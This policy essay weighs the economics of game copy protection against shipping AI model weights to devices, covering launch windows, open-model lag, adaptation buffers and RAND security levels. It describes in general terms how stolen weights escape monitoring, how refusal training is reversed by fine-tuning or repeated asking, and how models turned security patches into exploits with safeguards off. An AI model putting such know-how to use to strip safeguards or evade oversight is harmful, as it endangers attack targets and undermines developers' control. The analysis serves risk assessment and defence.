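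ISFE, the games industry's European trade association, rejected the 2015 result. Its *Ecorys Analysis on the Impact of Copyright Infringement* (2018) called the result counterintuitive and cited a review in which 22 of 25 studies found that piracy reduced revenue. But Poort and colleagues point out that few studies have looked at games, and that a separate statistical analysis of the literature could not rule out that piracy has no effect. ISFE doesn't publish estimates of the industry's losses because the effects vary so much between companies and types of game.

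Volckmann's result could be correct even if piracy has little effect on games overall. The surveys asked about all the games people had obtained in a year, old and new, while Volckmann studied the launches of games that publishers thought worth protecting. Similarly, Van der Ende and colleagues found no reliable effect for films and television series in general, but estimated that every ten illegal viewings of recent hit films displaced four legal ones. The evidence is therefore stronger for a loss at launch than for a loss across the industry, although the 20% figure comes from a single study.

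### Why delay is enough for a game

Paying to delay a crack makes sense for a publisher partly because a game's revenue falls quickly after release. If the $50 million arrived evenly over a year, moving the crack from week one to week six would protect only five weeks of income from a 19% loss, saving about $0.9 million instead of $7.5 million.

The publisher also loses only money, so it can weigh the expected loss against the price of licensing the copy protection. It keeps about 80% of its revenue even if the game is cracked immediately, and further piracy after the launch period costs it very little.

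A large publisher can also absorb a failure. Suppose it releases ten $50 million games, and crackers break the protection on three in the first week, while the protection on the other seven lasts until week twelve. The publisher loses $30 million out of $500 million, or 6%. If crackers broke the protection on all ten immediately, it would lose $100 million.

The publisher can remove the protection when it no longer helps. Volckmann saw little justification for keeping Denuvo beyond three months, and dropping it may attract customers who were waiting for its removal. IO Interactive added Denuvo to *007 First Light* only days before release, which surprised some people who had preordered. It removed Denuvo two months after launch, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026).

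Most publishers that remove Denuvo wait about a year, according to KitGuru. The licence terms may be one reason. The initial fee in the *Crysis* contract covered 12 months, so removing Denuvo after three months would have saved nothing on the licence.

### The calculation in 2026

A publisher gains nothing from Denuvo if pirates have a working copy on the day of release, as they did with several games in 2026, but it still has to pay the fee and still annoys its customers. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that a cracked version of *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced* was circulating before the game's release on 9 July.

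Whether to buy Denuvo therefore depends on the chance that it will hold. Suppose it will either last until week six or fail immediately. The initial fee of €140,000 is roughly $160,000, so for a $50 million game even a 2% chance of saving $7.5 million nearly covers it. Losing sales to annoyed customers matters more than the fee. If Denuvo drives away 1% of buyers, at a cost of $500,000, the chance has to be about 9% for the publisher to break even. If it drives away 3%, the chance has to be about 22%. For a game expected to earn $1 million, the same delay would save only $150,000, which wouldn't cover the fee even if Denuvo were certain to hold.

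These sums count the hypervisor bypass as an ordinary crack. But its security risks put some people off, which is one reason Van der Sar gives for the popularity of traditional cracks. Some of those people may have bought the game or waited.

*Resident Evil Requiem* had a bypass within hours and a traditional crack after about six weeks. Suppose the same happened to a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, and the bypass displaced half as many sales as a crack would have. The publisher would lose 7.5% of the game's revenue to the bypass before week six and another 5% to the crack afterwards, for a total of $6.25 million. A crack in release week would have cost $10 million, so Denuvo would still have saved $3.75 million. The one-half assumption is a guess, because there don't appear to be any published figures on how the bypasses affected sales.

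Because the bypass is a class break, a publisher with ten games also can't count on seven of them holding.

Legal action may give publishers back some of the protected time they have lost. The suit against voices38 also led the bypass group DenuvOwO to disband, and Sobiraj wonders whether Irdeto had hoped it would. If nobody continues the group's work, pirates may again have to wait for a traditional crack.

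## Whether a protected launch window is a sensible goal for model weights

Like a game publisher, an AI developer that ships weights to customers may want a protected launch window to preserve its early revenue. It may also want to keep its methods from rivals, or keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it. Delay helps much less with some of these goals than with others.

### Revenue and the open-model lag

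A model is easier to replace than a game, since few players who want one game will accept a different one. Customers who can download an open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone have the weights) that does the job equally well have little reason to buy or steal the protected one. For revenue, the useful window therefore ends when somebody extracts the weights or when an equally good open model appears, whichever comes first.

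The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how far open models trail the best closed ones by checking when a closed model first reached the same score. The table gives the latest figures from its *Open-weight models*.

| What Epoch AI compared | How far open models trail | Date of estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General capability | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
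| Hacking and other cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Models that run on consumer hardware | A year or less | August 2025 |

Open models were about three months behind the frontier in general capability in October 2025, so they haven't been steadily catching up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag on cyber skills at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill.

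A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, one of the open models AISI tested, "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

The consumer-hardware figure matters most for models on people's own devices, but it is also the oldest. Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

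All these figures measure distance from the frontier, the most capable models of the day. A model that fits on a phone is usually well behind the frontier, so an open model of equal capability may exist before it ships. The open Gemma 4, for example, may already match the next Gemini Nano.

### Two timelines

Suppose a developer ships a model that is better than any free one, somebody extracts it after six weeks, and an equally good open model appears after six months. Without a leak, the model's advantage would earn $1 million a week until the open model appears, or $26 million in total, and nothing afterward. Suppose also that a leak costs the developer a fifth of the remaining earnings, roughly the rate Volckmann estimated for cracked games.

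| When the weights leak | Revenue still to come | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | $26 million | $5.2 million |
| Week 6 | $20 million | $4 million |
| Week 26 or later | None | None |

Protecting the model for six weeks saves $1.2 million, or 23% of the loss from a leak at launch. For a game, the same delay saved about three-quarters of the loss. The model's protection would have to last more than 19 weeks to save that share.

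The advantage might instead shrink gradually as open models improve. If the same $26 million were spread over weekly amounts that fell steadily from $2 million to nothing, six weeks of protection would prevent about 41% of the loss. The one-fifth rate is only a guess for models, and it may be too high because most companies won't build a product on stolen weights.

If an equally good open model is already available at launch, the developer has no advantage to protect, and a leak after six weeks does almost no harm. Protection would still take engineering time, and it would often make the model slower or use more memory. The developer can earn money from the product around the model, as Apple does by selling phones, but that income doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret.

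A specialised model may have a longer window than either timeline suggests. Companies that sell face-recognition models to app makers, for example, may have data that no open developer can get. They should measure the lag for their own task instead of using a general average.

An AI developer also has fewer products to spread the risk across. A publisher with ten games can afford to lose the launch revenue of three, while an AI developer may have one main model and build the next version from it.

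### Trade secrets

Weights reveal some of a developer's methods. The policy research organisation RAND notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief might work out a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) from the structure of its weights. The inference program on the device reveals more. Simon learned a good deal about Apple's model without opening the weights or the program.

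But the weights don't contain a written account of how the developer chose its data or trained the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this knowledge is spread over source code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Somebody can pass on a valuable idea in a brief conversation, and protecting the weights file on a phone doesn't prevent that.

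Delay has some value because rivals may discover the same technique themselves within months. A developer that keeps a design secret for six of those months has kept most of its lead. A game publisher knows when its window has closed because pirates publish the cracked game, but a rival that has learned a useful technique will keep quiet, so the developer won't know whether its protection worked.

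Legal protection is also weaker than it may seem. In the United States, the owner of a trade secret must take reasonable steps to guard it, and learning the secret by taking apart a lawfully bought product isn't in itself improper. Encryption may help show that the developer took such steps, even if somebody later gets past it. A licence can forbid reverse engineering, but it won't stop people who ignore it.

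Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend limiting where a complete insight exists and who can see it. Copying it to a hundred million phones does the opposite, so a developer with a design worth hiding could ship an older or more ordinary one and use the new design only on its servers.

### Why harm may not fade after launch

Sales of a game fall because most people who want it have bought it, but the danger from a stolen model has no similar reason to fall. If a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, it can still do so a year later unless the hospital has improved its defences. During that year, more people may get a copy, write tools for it and own hardware that can run it.

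After a leak, the developer also cannot monitor or ban users the way it can when the model runs on its own server. If the app on the device includes filters, a thief who takes only the weights can run the model without those filters.

The remaining safeguard, the model's own refusals, is also easy to remove. A developer teaches a model to refuse by adjusting its weights until it declines harmful requests. A thief can reverse this by training the model on examples of harmful requests with helpful answers. This takes far less computing than the original training because the model already has the knowledge it needs to answer. AISI says that people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a test task, AISI got it to comply just by asking again a few times.

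The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that misuse is harder to trace when people run a model outside any monitored environment. A developer may therefore never learn that its stolen model is doing harm. The people harmed may not be the developer's customers, so it can't weigh their losses against its revenue the way a publisher weighs its own losses from piracy.

### Adaptation buffers

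Delay can still reduce harm if people use the time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer", the period between when frontier models show what attackers will soon be able to do and when attackers can do it.

Toner was responding to proposals to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips and locking down weights. The response starts from the fact that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. For example, at first only a few companies can afford to build a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, but a few years later such a model may run on a gaming laptop.

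A permanent ban would therefore have to cover smaller computers and more people over time. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because uranium is a physical bottleneck.

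Toner would instead use the buffer to make society harder to attack. Governments could help power and water utilities improve their security, and software companies could build the newest defensive tools into widely used products before attackers have equally good models. To defend against biological attacks, laboratories could screen DNA orders, and governments could stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these ideas as a sketch, not expert recommendations.

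The two ways to lengthen the buffer are to delay a model's spread for a limited time and to forecast dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation can begin sooner. Copy protection could help with the delay. But putting a dangerous model on customers' devices usually shortens the buffer, because the weights are easier to steal from those devices than from the developer's own servers, and copy protection recovers only some of the lost time.

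### Whether defenders use the time

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, describes this as a possible new norm of sharing dangerous abilities with defenders before attackers get them.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the company's engineers used the time. They improved their methods for directing such models and filtering the results, and the large number of useful findings changed their work within months. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

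However, Mozilla is an unusually capable defender because it employs full-time security teams and Firefox updates itself. Aspen Digital reviewed the months after the Mythos announcement and found that new models had sped up the discovery of flaws without making organisations any faster at fixing them.

Critics doubt that slower defenders can keep up. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, who opposes releasing the weights of dangerous models, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. CEPS questions who counts as a defender, since a buffer helps only those who get access or receive the resulting fixes.

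Toner accepts much of this. Several new threats could arrive at once, or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful that gradual adaptation would work against an AI system that escapes human control.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the problem into a formula. Defenders get a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before the adversary obtains an equivalent model and before the window closes. If both sides' times are random, the chance of this is

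μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the window in years, μ is the average yearly rate at which defenders deploy, and λ is the average yearly rate at which the adversary finds a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and the adversary needs three months (λ = 4). A one-year window then works only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better.

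The formula also shows that a typical launch window offers little. Commey's main illustration assumes that defenders need about five months (μ = 2.5) and the adversary about a year (λ = 0.95). At those speeds, defenders have a 24% chance of finishing in time with a six-week window and a 60% chance with a six-month window. The speeds are assumptions, but defenders that need months will rarely finish in six weeks.

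Commey objects to delay mainly because it may hold back the wrong people. A state can steal a model, imitate it or use a foreign one, while a small hospital can't, so restricting a model can slow the hospital more than the state. But release also helps the many opportunists who could never have found a substitute, so it isn't always better.

### AI-assisted reverse engineering

Denuvo lasted as long as it did partly because very few people were able and willing to break it. AI models now do a growing share of that kind of work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn a security update into an attack on computers that hadn't installed it. An update shows attackers what it fixes, but finding the flaw in compiled code and writing a working attack used to take experts weeks. The paper cites a 2020 analysis in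 which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

The harder test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public. Each model received the old and new versions of the program, a tool's attempt to reconstruct the code, and Microsoft's short public notice. Claude Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the flaws within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. For eight of them, it then built a complete attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each. The best of the other models came close but didn't complete one.

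Anthropic had switched off its safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer couldn't have got the same attacks just by asking. But open models are close behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Neither team tried to extract a model from a phone, and both gave the AI a patch that pointed to the flaw. A thief would often have the same advantage, because when a phone maker patches its kernel or a trusted program in its secure hardware, the thief can study the patch and exploit the flaw on a phone that already has the model but never installed the patch.

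All this pushes towards shorter windows, especially for protection that relies on obfuscation. Obfuscation works by making analysis tedious, which doesn't deter an AI system. It can also test each extraction attempt by checking whether the copied weights run, so it can keep trying without a person to judge the results.

Secure hardware may fare better. Its designers can use the same AI models to find mistakes before they ship, and fixing a mistake in a small trusted program removes it permanently. No fix can do the same for an obfuscated program, because it must always contain what it hides. Physical attacks such as tapping memory still require equipment and manual skill, though AI can help with planning and analysis.

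### Which attackers a window can hold off

RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and sorts attackers by capability into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each level has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which a system reaches if it can probably stop attackers of that kind. The last column of the table gives a rough counterpart from copy protection.

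| Levels | Attackers, according to RAND | Rough counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Someone who unpacks an app |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | A skilled cracker with many other targets |
| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A rival that hires a team, or the Miqu leaker |
| OC4, SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A state that wants the model |
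| OC5, SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A state that wants it above almost anything else |

RAND lists example measures for each security level. From SL2 up, weights are stored only on servers. At SL3, authorised users reach them only through software that makes copying difficult, and SL4 adds confidential computing, which runs the model inside protected hardware. RAND wrote the list for developers' own systems and doesn't intend it as a compliance standard. Still, a model shipped to phones doesn't meet the SL2 example, because its weights are stored on the device.

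The June 2024 revision of the report made only small corrections. Later work has extended the levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied them to trade secrets, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) began to turn the top level into a standard for data centres. Neither is much help to a developer that wants to protect weights on customers' devices.

AI may also let attackers do things that used to require a higher level of capability. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 report, expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with few resources. The 2024 report's estimates of what each group could do were explicitly for the time it was written.

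### How long a window could last now

Nobody has measured how long protection lasts on a shipped model that many skilled people badly want. The record of films, games and apps, combined with the open-model lag, supports only rough guesses:

| What the developer ships | Rough window | What probably ends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A phone model with an open equal | None | The open model |
| A frontier-level model in a device's ordinary memory | Days to weeks | Extraction |
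| A frontier-level model entirely inside a device's secure hardware | Weeks to about six months | Either |
| A frontier-level model on a few partners' inspected servers | Four to seven months | The open model, unless someone inside leaks it sooner |

The second row could be too pessimistic. Security Explorations, for example, needed about nine months to get past PlayReady's software protection. But it was a one-person lab working without the help of 2026's AI models, and a valuable model would attract more attackers. The third row is the least certain, because phones don't yet run frontier-level models this way and one flaw in a popular chip could end the window at once.

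These guesses are for attackers who work outside the most capable states. A state might have the weights much sooner without anyone noticing.

### A modest goal or false comfort

People who favour a launch window can argue that all physical security only delays an attacker. Manufacturers sell safes rated by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools, and these safes are useful even though they would eventually fail. A developer can set a similar target for a model, such as 60 days, which is more honest than promising that the weights are secure. It can then pay a skilled team to attack the product before launch and see how far they get.

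Imperfect protection also keeps some people out altogether. Commey notes that removable safeguards can still deter opportunists who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Protecting the weights adds another obstacle, at least until somebody publishes a copy. If theft of a model would cost only money, the developer can decide whether to buy protection by comparing its price with the losses it would likely prevent.

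The opposing case is that encryption can sway the decision to ship before the launch. Suppose a company's safety team would never agree to publish a model's weights, but approves shipping them in encrypted form. Its approval depends entirely on the encryption. If the team had expected the encryption to fail after six weeks, it might have refused, in which case the main effect of the encryption was to make a bad decision look reasonable.

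A target of 60 days is also hard to check. If the hired team fails, the developer learns only that this team couldn't extract the weights with the tools and time it had. Nothing in Denuvo's five good years indicated that the hypervisor bypass was coming. After launch, the developer can count the days until somebody posts the weights online, but a state may have taken the model long before then without posting it.

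The case for delay is convincing when the goal is to protect revenue, because the developer bears most of the loss and public copies do the most damage. The case is much weaker when the goal is to prevent misuse, because other people bear the harm, the window is probably shorter than they need to prepare, and nobody can be sure when it has closed.

### The publication-date test

To avoid trusting the protection too much, a developer can assume that the weights will be public on a specific date and ask whether releasing the model is still acceptable. That date should be when a capable attacker could plausibly have the weights, which may be well before the developer expects the protection to fail. For a model in a phone's ordinary memory, it could be a week after launch.

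The developer should test the model as a thief would use it, with its filters removed and its refusals trained away. Commey notes that OpenAI did something similar with its open gpt-oss models in 2025. It trained them adversarially and evaluated the results before publishing the weights. A company that plans to keep its weights secret has the same reason to run such tests.

The developer should then compare the result with what people can already download. A leak adds little danger if an equally capable open model exists, but it may add a great deal if the shipped model is six months ahead of open ones. Developers shouldn't justify the risk by assuming that open models will catch up, because an equally dangerous one may never be released.

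Shipping a small model that summarises notifications would be acceptable even if its weights became public on launch day. A face-recognition company might find that publication would ruin its business without endangering anyone, and it can choose to risk its own money. For a model that writes attacks from security updates, a launch window that ended with a leak after six weeks would be too short if hospitals needed six months to prepare.

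The answer for that last model may change. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same model can be above or below the acceptable level of risk, depending on how well society can cope when it is released. If the developer is counting on hospitals to improve their defences, it should say which defences, who will install them and how it will check the installation. Until the defences are in place, it can keep the model on its servers and repeat the test later.

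For some models, it would be worse for a rival state alone to get the weights than for them to be published, because defenders wouldn't have them and might not know that they need to prepare. For a model that would matter to a state, the developer should also ask whether release would be acceptable if one hostile government had a secret copy on launch day. If not, it shouldn't put the weights on devices that anyone can buy.
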